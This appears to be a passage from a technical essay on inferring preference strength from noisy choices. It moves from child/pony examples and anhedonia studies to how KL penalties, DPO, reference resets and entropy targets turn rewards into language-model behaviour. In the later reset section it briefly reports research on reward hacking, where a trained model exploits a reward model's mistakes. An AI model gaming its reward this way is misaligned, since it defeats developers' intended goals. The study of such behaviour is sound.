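Suppose a child choosing between a bicycle and the same bicycle with a bell picks the one with the bell 99% of the time, although she would hardly mind going without the bell. She can't decide between the plain bicycle and a pony, and picks each half the time. Under Debreu's theorem, the plain bicycle and the pony then have the same utility, so she should pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony 99% of the time. But a bell is too small to settle a choice between a bicycle and a pony, and she would more plausibly pick the bicycle with the bell 53% of the time, which would violate the quadruple condition.

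The statistician Leonard Savage put a similar case to Luce in a letter, which Baccelli and Mongin retell. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly toward the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly toward the bicycle. Yet he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. Utility differences have to add up, so two small differences can't make a large one. If he follows each slight leaning 53% of the time, the logit model predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 56% of the time. Luce and Suppes discussed the example at length in 1965 and conceded that they could not fully accommodate it.

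The child chooses the bicycle with the bell so reliably because the comparison is easy. The two bicycles are otherwise identical, so she has no reason to pick the one without it. To choose between a bicycle and a pony, she has to weigh quite different attractions against each other, and her judgment of each can vary from day to day.

One way to defend the random-utility model is to let the noise in similar options be correlated. Suppose the noise in each option is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the bicycle with the bell has 0.1 more utility than either the pony or the bicycle without the bell. The noise in the pony is unrelated to the noise in the bicycle, so the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony 53% of the time. If the noise in the two bicycles has a correlation of 0.999, the noise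 in their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.045, and she picks the one with the bell 99% of the time. Batley notes that McFadden's later models allow this kind of correlation. But if noise can be correlated, a single probability no longer shows how strong a preference is, because it also depends on how much noise the two options share.

Another reply is to compare both bicycles with the same third option, the pony. The bell raises the log-odds of choosing the bicycle over the pony by 0.12, whereas comparing the two bicycles directly gives 4.6. The smaller number seems to describe how much she wants the bell much better. This works if the two bicycles are equally hard to compare with a pony, which seems reasonable here but would be difficult to check for less similar options. We could also ask what she would give up for the bell, since a child who always picks it when it is free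 may still refuse to pay a dollar for it.

Suppes proposed a way to compare the strengths of preferences without noise. A woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which improvement she values more. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most promising of Suppes's methods because she makes a real choice about the difference between options. One objection is that an experimenter would have to force her to choose when both swaps made her worse off. Baccelli and Mongin answer that ordinary experiments also give people artificial instructions, and that the experimenter can infer the order of two losses from the order of the corresponding gains.

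A defender of choice probabilities could instead give up the idea that strengths add. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter allow for theories in which strength belongs to a pair of options and isn't a difference between two utilities. In regret theory, for example, a person compares each option with the one they would be turning down. On this view, the child does strongly prefer the bell when the only alternative is the same bicycle without it. The view is consistent, but it makes strength much less useful. We couldn't use her strong preference for the bell to decide how to weigh it against her other wishes, which was the reason for wanting to measure strength.

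Baccelli and Mongin also reject Suppes's reading of choice probabilities for a more general reason. Economists developed these models for people who either have no stable ranking of the options or have one and make mistakes in acting on it. They argue that it would be strange to credit such people with an exact ordering of preference differences. This is convincing for people with no stable ranking but less so for people who make mistakes, since someone with definite preferences might well make fewer mistakes when she cares more about the outcome. The bell objection is stronger because it applies even to people with definite preferences.

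### Weak desire or noisy choice?

Anhedonia, a common symptom of depression, is a reduced ability to enjoy rewards or respond to them. If noisy choices measure how strongly people want things, anhedonia ought to show up in them. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, looked for it in six datasets with 392 sessions by 313 participants. In each trial, a mouth appeared on a face for a tenth of a second, and the participant reported whether it was long or short (13 or 11.5 millimeters in most of the datasets). Correct answers earned a reward 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other. Guessing the better-rewarded length when in doubt therefore earned more rewards, and most people gradually learn to do so.

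Huys and colleagues modeled this learning with an expected reward Q, which changes after each trial:

new Q = Q + ε(ρr − Q)

Here r is 1 if the participant received a reward and 0 otherwise, ε is the learning rate, and ρ is the participant's sensitivity to reward. If rewards arrive three quarters of the time and ρ is 2, Q settles around 1.5, and the learning rate determines how quickly it gets there. The log-odds of each choice depend on the Q values and on a separate term for how closely the participant follows the instructions.

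People who scored higher on a questionnaire about anhedonic depression had lower reward sensitivity but not lower learning rates. A difference in reward sensitivity also explained the behavior of people with major depression better than a difference in learning rate did. This evidence is limited, because a model with no group differences did nearly as well as either of these. Huys and colleagues also estimated both quantities from the same choices, and a change in one could partly offset a change in the other.

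The model used by Huys and colleagues has no temperature, which is the larger problem for measuring desire. Many learning models multiply the Q values by an inverse temperature before turning them into probabilities. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, and so does halving the reward sensitivity, ρ. Huys and colleagues acknowledge that inverse temperature can substitute exactly for reward sensitivity in their task. So a participant who cares less about the money can look identical to one who cares more but chooses more randomly.

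The instruction term offers some help, because a participant whose choices were noisier in general would also follow the instructions less reliably. A fall in reward sensitivity alone therefore suggests something specific to rewards, but it could still be noise that affects only the part of the choice that depends on reward. Huys and colleagues suggest looking at the brain instead, because some researchers have linked random exploration to noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that the brain may not use in the same way to value rewards.

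Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, seem to have reached a different conclusion. They asked 155 people aged 16 to 25 to learn which of two shapes more often led to a picture of a puppy, the better reward, instead of an adult dog. In another part of the task, participants learned which shape required fewer button presses. The model that fitted best had a learning rate and a temperature but no reward sensitivity. People with more anhedonia had higher temperatures, which Sahni and colleagues interpret as more exploratory choice. The correlations were small (about 0.16) and were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

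Since this model had no reward sensitivity parameter, weaker desire could only have appeared as a higher temperature. Sahni and colleagues cite the 2013 study once as evidence of lower reward sensitivity and once as evidence of more variable choices. Their clearest evidence about desire came from asking participants. Those who looked forward to pleasures less also said they liked the puppy pictures less and wanted to see them less, and these correlations did survive correction.

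Sahni and colleagues also summarize Pike and Robinson's 2022 meta-analysis of learning in depression and anxiety. A conventional analysis found that patients chose more randomly than other people, but this difference disappeared when Pike and Robinson used simulations to account for variation in the tasks and models.

The most recent study, *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), found no reliable link between anhedonia and reward sensitivity. It screened 1,000 people online and selected 111 with high anhedonia and 95 with almost none. Participants chose repeatedly among three options whose chances of a win and of a loss changed over time. Average reward sensitivity was 5.89 in the anhedonic group and 5.53 in the other, a small difference opposite to the expected direction, and the data favored no difference by about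 five to one. Learning rates and sensitivity to losses did not differ reliably either.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then added a lapse rate, which is the chance that a participant ignores the values and picks at random, and still found no difference between the groups. Greater reward sensitivity can always offset a higher temperature, but it can't fully offset lapses. Someone who picks at random among three options on 10% of trials will choose her favorite at most 93% of the time, however large its value. So researchers can separate some kinds of noise from weak desire, but not the noise that temperature represents in the logit model.

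These results don't rule out an effect in people with severe depression, because Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited from the general population and used a different task. But the three studies together give little support for diagnosing weak desire from choices. The one clear result, from 2013, has two explanations that the task can't distinguish.

### What response times add

Even inferring that someone prefers the option she picks more than half the time, as we have so far, requires an assumption about the noise. Let D be the amount by which x's total exceeds y's on a given occasion, so that the average of D is u(x) − u(y). Suppose D is 1 on 60% of occasions and −4 on the rest. She picks x more often, but the average of D is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so y has the higher utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that such assumptions can determine a study's conclusions. In one dataset, assuming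 equal noise in all choices favored rivals to expected utility theory, and allowing the noise to vary removed their advantage.

They propose using the time people take to decide. People usually decide faster when the options are further apart, whether they are judging which of two numbers is larger or choosing a favorite color. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a larger gap between the two totals always leads to a faster decision, but they don't need to know how much faster. In the example above, the person would pick y quickly, because the gap is 4, and x slowly, because the gap is only 1. Her quick choices of y suggest that she may prefer it.

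Their first theorem turns this into a test. Suppose that for every time limit, she picks x within the limit on at least as many occasions as she picks y within it. Then x's utility is at least as high as y's. The reason is that decisions faster than a given limit are those where the gap exceeds some size v. The test therefore establishes that D is above v at least as often as it is below −v, for every v. And the average of D is

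∫ [Pr(D > v) − Pr(D < −v)] dv, taken over all positive v,

which can't be negative if the bracket never is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the test always identifies the preferred option when the noise is symmetric, as it is in the logit model's utility differences.

The second theorem comes closer to measuring the strength of a preference. If D is symmetric around its average m, and m is positive, then D is above 2m as often as it is below 0, which is how often she picks y. She chooses faster when the gap is larger, so if she picks x with probability p, the choices where D is above 2m are the fastest (1 − p)/p of her choices of x. The slowest of these shows how long she takes when the gap is exactly 2m, and a shorter time means a larger m.

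For example, suppose she picks z over x 80% of the time and z over y 60% of the time. We look at the fastest quarter of her choices of z over x and the fastest two thirds of her choices of z over y. If the slowest response is 1.2 seconds in the first group and 1.5 seconds in the second, z's lead over x is larger than its lead over y, so she prefers y to x. We can infer this even if we have never seen her choose between x and y. Unlike a comparison of the two percentages, this method doesn't assume that the noise was equally large in both pairs.

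If the noise does have the same distribution in every pair, a third theorem predicts exact probabilities. The gap between z and x is above its average half the time, and those occasions are the fastest 62.5% of her choices of z over x (0.5 divided by 0.8). If these all take less than 1.4 seconds, the probability that she will pick x over y is the share of her choices between z and y in which she picked z in less than 1.4 seconds. With logit noise, that share would be 27%.

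The second theorem could in principle solve the problem of the bell, but the method assumes that the same gap in utility takes the same time to decide, whatever the options are. Under the model with shared noise, the bicycle with the bell has a lead of 0.1 over both the plain bicycle and the pony, so both comparisons should take the same time. But a child would presumably choose the bell over no bell at once, because having one is obviously better. From her fast response, the method would infer a large difference in utility. Easy comparisons make choices both faster and more consistent, so response times alone can't show whether she chose quickly because the comparison was easy or because her preference was strong.

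Response times don't provide an absolute scale either. If we multiply all the utilities and noise by ten, every gap is ten times larger, but the choices and times stay the same provided that choosing across a gap of 10 now takes as long as choosing across a gap of 1 did before. The same is true of drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Multiplying the strength of the evidence, the noise and the threshold by the same number doesn't change what she chooses or when.

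Response times could still help distinguish weak desire from noisy choice, if we assume that two groups of people take equally long over equal gaps. A group that cared less about rewards would have smaller gaps and so tend to decide more slowly. A group with noisier choices would tend to decide faster, because noise pushes the totals apart and makes the gaps larger on average. The anhedonic participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study responded faster on average than the others, which fits noise better than weak desire. But Ramaswamy and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and people who were in more of a hurry would have produced the same result.

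## How does a KL penalty tie reward to a reference model?

A developer who trains a language model with a KL penalty sets the penalty's strength, β, so its value is known, unlike the corresponding noise scale in a person's choices, which nobody can look up. The penalty measures how far the model has moved from a known earlier model, called the reference model. The trained model's behavior depends on the rewards, on β and on how likely the reference model was to give each answer.

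Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments. Finally, they train the language model to maximize

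J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete answer, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference model, which is the fine-tuned model in this case. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is only reliable on answers like the ones people judged, and because the language model might otherwise give one high-scoring answer every time. The training program subtracts β·ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward for each answer. If the model is now about 2.72 times as likely to give an answer as the reference model was, the reward for that answer falls by β.

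### The best policy under the penalty

The argument for the entropy bonus also works here: at the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer, a, to another, b, gains nothing. For each unit of probability moved, the reward changes by r(b) − r(a), and the divergence changes by ln(π(b)/π_ref(b)) − ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)). The first change must equal β times the second. Rearranged, this means

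r(a) − β·ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) = r(b) − β·ln(π(b)/π_ref(b))

The equation holds for every pair of answers, so the quantity on each side is the same for all of them. Solving for π and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that no other policy scores as high. When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

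ln(π*(a)/π*(b)) = ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

This is the log-odds rule from the entropy bonus with one extra term, the log-odds in the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives a common answer 90% of the time and a rare answer 10% of the time, and the rare answer's reward is higher by 1. The reference odds of the rare answer are 1 to 9. At a β of 1, training multiplies these odds by e, so the model gives the rare answer 23% of the time. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies them by e¹⁰, so the model gives the rare answer 99.96% of the time. Keeping β at 1 and multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect.

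For the two answers to become equally likely, the rare one has to earn β·ln 9 more, or about 2.2β.

| β | How often the model gives the rare answer if it earns 1 more | Extra reward the rare answer needs to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 22 |
| 1 | 23% | 2.2 |
| 0.455 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.22 |

The pattern is explained by the size of the KL penalty for always giving the rare answer. A model that did this would have a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the reference model. At a β of 1, the penalty would be 2.3, which is more than the 0.9 gain in expected reward. At a β of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.23, which is less than the gain.

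Real answers are long, and their reference probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose one answer is the same as another except for ten extra words at the end, and the reference model would add each of those words half the time. The longer answer's log probability under the reference model is then 6.9 nats lower. At a β of 0.1, it needs 0.69 more reward to become as likely as the shorter one.

### The reference model as a prior

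If the reference model gives every answer equally often, its log-odds are all zero and the formula becomes the softmax policy. So for a single choice, the entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

We can also turn any KL penalty into an entropy bonus. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, shows that replacing one reference with another is equivalent to adding β times the log of their ratio to the reward. Replacing a uniform reference with the 90/10 one therefore has the same effect as raising the common answer's reward by 2.2β relative to the rare one's. At a β of 1, an agent with an entropy bonus and rewards of 2.2 for the common answer and 1 for the rare one would choose exactly as the trained model does. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether a preference for the common answer came from the reward or from the reference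 model.

A good reference model removes one difficulty with the entropy bonus. Under that bonus, replacing lever B with four identical copies cut the agent's chance of pulling A from 73% to 40%. Under a KL penalty, if the reference gives A half the probability and divides the other half among the copies, the agent still pulls A 73% of the time. Likewise, a reference model that almost never writes gibberish keeps meaningless texts from outweighing sensible ones through their vast number.

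Fan reads the formula as a form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For example, a doctor who puts the chance of a disease at 10% and then sees a test result 2.72 times as probable in people who have it as in people who don't should raise the chance to 23%. In the formula, the reference model supplies the prior, and r/β is the log of the evidence, in nats. Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. It doesn't come from an observation, and a developer who halves β doubles the log-evidence without learning anything new.

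We can also weaken the reference model's influence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) raises the reference probabilities to a power, which multiplies their log-odds by that power. A power of 0.5 turns 90/10 into 75/25, and an extra reward of 1 at a β of 1 then brings the rare answer to 48% instead of 23%. A power of 0 makes the reference uniform. Wang and colleagues point out that exp(r), once normalized, is also a probability distribution over answers, so the trained model is a weighted pool of that distribution and the reference. The math treats the two alike, so we can tell which is the reference only from how the model was trained.

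### Why small penalties narrow what a model says

Developers often set β, the weight on the KL penalty, far below 1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work out the consequences at 0.001, which they describe as a common value. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and one earns 0.1 more reward, the best policy gives that answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as often as the other. Each further 0.1 of reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰ again, because the log-odds rise linearly with reward. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus with a small weight also turns small differences in reward into very large odds.

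In mode collapse, a model ends up giving one answer, or a few, when many others would be just as good. Extreme odds are one cause. Mode collapse can also happen when all the good answers have the same reward, as when a program checks a math problem and awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward term then drops out of the log-odds between correct answers. If the reference model gives one correct answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the best policy keeps giving them in a ratio of nine to one, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio.

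When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer the policy favors. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at a β of 0.25/1.9, or 0.132. The trained policy switched from the first answer to the second between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

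MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, aims to make a model give all the good answers equally often. It gives the less likely ones just enough extra reward to offset their lower probability under the reference model. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, the rarer one gets β·ln 9 more reward. The developers want the model to be indifferent between them, so the larger reward shouldn't be read as a stronger preference for the rarer answer.

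GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by training a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, regardless of β. Most settled on 1, which the original model favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often.

The formula implies that a model should keep the reference model's mix of 1s and 2s, so it doesn't by itself predict the collapse. A run should end on 1 alone only if the reference model hardly ever gave 2, and no run should end on 2. The collapse probably happens because a small penalty is too weak to preserve the mix. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, always answering 1 would have a divergence of 0.69 nats, which lowers the score by only 0.0007 at a β of 0.001. Chance differences in which answers the program sampled early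 in training could easily outweigh that.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes rewards of 1 and 0. Without a KL penalty, every policy that is always correct has the same score, whether it gives one correct answer or thousands. If a penalty is added and its weight β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the one you would get by sampling from the reference model and throwing away the wrong answers.

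Dymetman also calculates how small β must be for the best policy to be correct 90% of the time. If the reference model is correct 10% of the time, β has to be 0.23. If it is correct half the time, β can be 0.45, and if it is correct 90% of the time, it needs no training. So at a β of 0.45, a model that started at 50% reaches 90%, but one that started at 10% reaches only about 50%, although both earn the same reward for being correct. For this reason, Dymetman argues that a target accuracy is easier to interpret than β.

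All of this assumes the model can represent the best policy. Dymetman shows what can happen when it can't, using a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence earns 1 if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. It can still match the two reliably by repeating a single symbol. At a β of 0.2 it wrote 000, 111 or 222 about 97% of the time, and at 0.1 it wrote 000 alone 97% of the time. If we kept only the reference model's correct sequences, the six that don't repeat a single symbol would make up about 49% of them. Someone applying the log-odds formula to the trained model would infer that 000 earned much more than the others, although all nine correct sequences earned 1.

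Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues (2026) blame the direction of the KL divergence minimized in this kind of training, which favors a model that covers part of the target distribution well over one that covers all of it roughly. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can match the whole target in either direction, and that the target itself is often narrow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Dymetman's toy example supports the first explanation for models that can't represent the target. But a language model can represent any mix of 1s and 2s, so its collapse on that task needs a different explanation, such as a penalty too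 weak to correct for chance.

The direction of the penalty also changes how rewards become probabilities. RLHF normally uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), but some programs penalize KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may have done so by accident. The best policy is then

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number, larger than any of the rewards, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the 90/10 example, this policy gives the rare answer 32% of the time at a β of 1 and 91% at a β of 0.1, compared with 23% and 99.96% under the usual penalty. Multiplying the rewards by ten still has the same effect as dividing β by ten. But an observer who saw the 91% and assumed the usual penalty would estimate the difference in reward at 0.45 instead of 1.

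### Where the rewards get their unit

The 1 that a developer awards for a correct answer is an arbitrary number. Scores from a reward model trained on human judgments do have a unit, because the model normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the logit model with its noise scale fixed at 1.

Training sets the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If the raters had the same opinions but judged more carelessly, all these differences would shrink.

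Substituting these rewards into the best policy gives

policy odds = reference odds × (rater odds)^(1/β)

Suppose 55% of raters prefer one of two answers, and the reference model gives both equally often. At a β of 1, the trained model gives the preferred answer 55% of the time. At a β of 0.1, it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.01 it gives the other answer about once in 500 million tries. The raters' nearly even split determines the reward r in all three cases, but the developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

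Rewards in this unit measure how consistently people choose, which is not always how much they care. If two answers differ only by a typo and 99% of raters choose the clean one, the difference in reward is 4.6. If 80% of raters prefer a sound medical explanation to a muddled one, the difference is only 1.4. Raters choose the clean answer so consistently because the comparison is easy, as it was for the bicycle with a bell. Training at a β of 1 would multiply the odds of the clean answer over the one with the typo by 99, and the odds of the sound explanation over the muddled one by only 4. A 73% majority can also hide strong disagreement, as it did with the train commuters.

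The unit fails when raters agree unanimously, because the best-fitting reward difference is then infinite. Going from 90% to 99% agreement adds 2.4 to the difference, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds another 2.3. If a dataset contains a single judgment for each pair of answers, every pair looks unanimous. The fitted rewards then stay finite only because the network has to score similar answers similarly, or because the developer stops training or limits the scores.

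Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted judgments nor the best policy. Since the judgments only compare answers to the same prompt, a score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for a poem written for another prompt doesn't mean that the recipe is better or that the trained model prefers writing recipes.

### Reading the reward off the model

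If we know the best policy, we can recover the reward by taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging it:

r(x, y) = β·ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. In the 90/10 example at a β of 1, training raised the rare answer's probability from 10% to 23%, a log-ratio of 0.84, and lowered the common answer's from 90% to 77%, a log-ratio of −0.16. The log-ratios differ by 1, which is how much more reward the rare answer received. At a β of 0.1, they differ by 10, and multiplying by β gives 1 again. If we didn't know β, we would know only that the difference in reward was 10 times β.

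An observer also needs the reference model to tell which answer training rewarded more. At a β of 1, the trained model still gives the common answer more than three times as often as the rare one, even though training rewarded the rare answer more. From the trained model's log-odds alone, an observer would infer a preference of 1.2 nats for the common answer.

Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to simplify RLHF. They replaced the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the log-ratios, which lets a developer train the language model directly on people's judgments, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method (DPO) did as well as or better than standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and holding a short dialogue in their experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, every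 set of rewards corresponds to some policy, apart from shifts that affect all the answers to a prompt equally. But a policy alone doesn't determine the rewards, because a different reference model gives different rewards for the same policy.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and RLHF have the same goal only if the best RLHF policy favors the answers people prefer. The 90/10 example breaks that condition when β is 1 and 73% of raters prefer the rare answer, because the best policy still gives the common one 77% of the time. In such cases, they argue, DPO only improves on the reference model and can stall before the model favors the answer people prefer, because the training signal weakens as the model improves. Their alternative adds a constraint that pushes the model to give the preferred answer more often than the other.

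Stalling is a practical worry, but the identity holds without the condition. With unlimited judgments, the DPO loss for this pair is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios equals the raters' log-odds. That puts the rare answer at 23%, which is also the RLHF optimum. Both methods use people's judgments to correct the reference model, and a moderate majority can't overcome a strong initial tendency unless β is small.

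With limited data, DPO can have the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Fisch and coauthors that the rewards implied by DPO overfit and grow toward infinity, often leaving a model that gives even the preferred answers almost no probability. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so both answers can become much less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

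### When the reference model changes

Developers can also replace the reference model during training. In a reference reset, the current model becomes the new reference, and the penalty starts again from zero. Each complete round of training multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) and normalizes it, so after k rounds

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(k·r(x, y)/β)

This is the best policy for one round with the original reference and a KL coefficient of β/k. In Bayesian terms, the developer has counted the same evidence k times. With β = 1, the rare answer goes from 10% to 23% after one round, 45% after two and 69% after three. After ten rounds it reaches 99.96%, the same as after one round with β = 0.1.

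Resets make it harder to infer a reward from the model, because we have to choose which reference to use in the DPO identity. With a β of 1, the identity gives the correct reward difference of 1 if we compare the final model with the one from the ninth round, but 10 if we compare it with the original model. To correct the 10, we would have to know how many resets there were.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived the equivalence and tested whether it holds in practice. They trained four language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human preferences. This model labeled the pairs used to train a smaller reward model, and later judged the finished summaries against reference summaries written by people. This table shows how often the larger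 reward model preferred the trained model's summary.

| Model | Fixed reference model | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed β values on the smaller Pythia model, and none did as well as the resets. This suggests that resets do more than lower β.

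They suggest that the difference comes from the path of training. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. When they kept training past that point, the model settled into a region where small changes to its parameters hardly affected the reward. The smaller reward model also agreed better with the larger one there, so the reward was more accurate at the start of the next round. On this account, resets make the model less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The measurements for the smaller Pythia model fit this explanation, but they don't show that this flatness caused the improvement.

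The advantage didn't carry over to every task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest model (17.4% against 16.9%), slightly worse for the middle one (27.1% against 27.6%) and clearly worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%). In the summarization task, adding resets to DPO changed the results by less than two percentage points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that the effect was small because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

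The equivalence is a theorem about fully optimized policies, so these results don't refute it, but they show that real training can end at a different policy. Fan similarly cautions that practical RLHF algorithms only approximate the closed-form optimum. So even someone who knows the rewards, the original reference model and the β used in every round can't reliably calculate how often the finished model will give each answer.

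## Which training methods cancel the effect of reward scale?

Reward scale affects behavior under an entropy bonus or a KL penalty because the developer fixes the coefficient, α or β, and lets training determine how random the agent becomes or how far it moves from the reference model. Developers often fix the amount of randomness or movement instead and let the coefficient adjust. Multiplying every reward by ten then multiplies the coefficient by ten too, and the agent behaves as before. Other methods cancel the scale by dividing rewards by their spread, or by using only their order.

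### Fixing the entropy instead of the temperature

Suppose an agent must maximize its reward from levers A and B while keeping its entropy at 0.58 nats or more. With two levers, an entropy of 0.58 nats means probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the best policy pulls the better lever 73% of the time, whether its reward is higher by 0.001, 1 or 10.

The temperature is still there, as a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price that turns a constraint into part of the score. If p is the probability of pulling A, the score is

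p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B + α·(H(p) − 0.58)

For any given α, the best p follows the usual log-odds rule, ln(p/(1 − p)) = (r_A − r_B)/α. The correct α is the one that brings the entropy to exactly 0.58. That entropy corresponds to log-odds of 1, so

α = r_A − r_B

When the rewards change from 1 and 0 to 10 and 0, α rises from 1 to 10, and the agent still pulls A 73% of the time.

The same holds for any number of actions and steps. Whether a policy has enough entropy doesn't depend on the rewards, so rescaling them doesn't change which policies are permitted. The best permitted policy also stays the same, as it would without the entropy requirement.

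Soft actor-critic, the robot-training algorithm, finds α automatically in the version that Haarnoja and colleagues published in their second 2018 paper. After each round of learning, the program takes a small step that reduces

J(α) = α·(H(π) − H̄)

where H̄ is the target entropy. If the policy is more random than the target, the step lowers α, and if it is less random, the step raises α. The cancellation is therefore exact only once α has settled. An agent whose rewards suddenly grow tenfold will act too predictably until α catches up.

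Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with a fixed temperature to training with a target entropy. With a fixed temperature, three standard simulated robots learned well when the reward scale was between about 1 and 10, but a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, needed a scale roughly 100 times larger. With a target entropy, about the same range of targets worked for all four robots. A physical Minitaur then learned to walk in two hours with the settings from the simulations.

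"Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications" sets the target entropy at −1 nat for each dimension of the action. For a control that runs from −1 to 1, this is as random as choosing uniformly from an interval 0.37 wide. A fixed target removes the dependence on the units of reward, but the result still depends on the units of action, because the entropy of a continuous action changes with them.

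### Relative stakes still count

Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the agent's average entropy over the states it visits, so that it can act predictably where one action is clearly better and explore elsewhere. Differences in stakes between states therefore still affect what it does.

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B in two situations that occur equally often. A's reward is higher than B's by 1 in the first and by 3 in the second, and the agent's entropy has to average 0.39 nats. Then α is 1, and the agent chooses A 73% of the time in the first situation and 95% in the second. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises α to 10 but doesn't change either percentage. The log-odds of choosing A are still 1 and 3, so an observer can tell that the second reward difference is three times the first.

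If only the second difference grows tenfold, to 30, α rises to 7.3. The agent then pulls A 98% of the time in the second situation but only 53% in the first, where the rewards haven't changed. Its choices in the second situation are so predictable that they contribute almost no entropy, so its choices in the first have to be more random to compensate. With a fixed temperature, the agent would still pull A 73% of the time in the first situation. Someone who watched only that situation might conclude that the agent had almost stopped preferring A.

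The method can also fail to reach its target. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor–Critic*, ran soft actor-critic on Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, they set a target of 0.022 nats, but the entropy leveled off near 0.1, probably because some actions had almost the same effect, so the program kept lowering α exponentially. As α approaches zero, it stops reflecting the size of the rewards, and the agent becomes an ordinary reward maximizer, whose best policy doesn't depend on reward scale.

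### KL budgets and adaptive penalties

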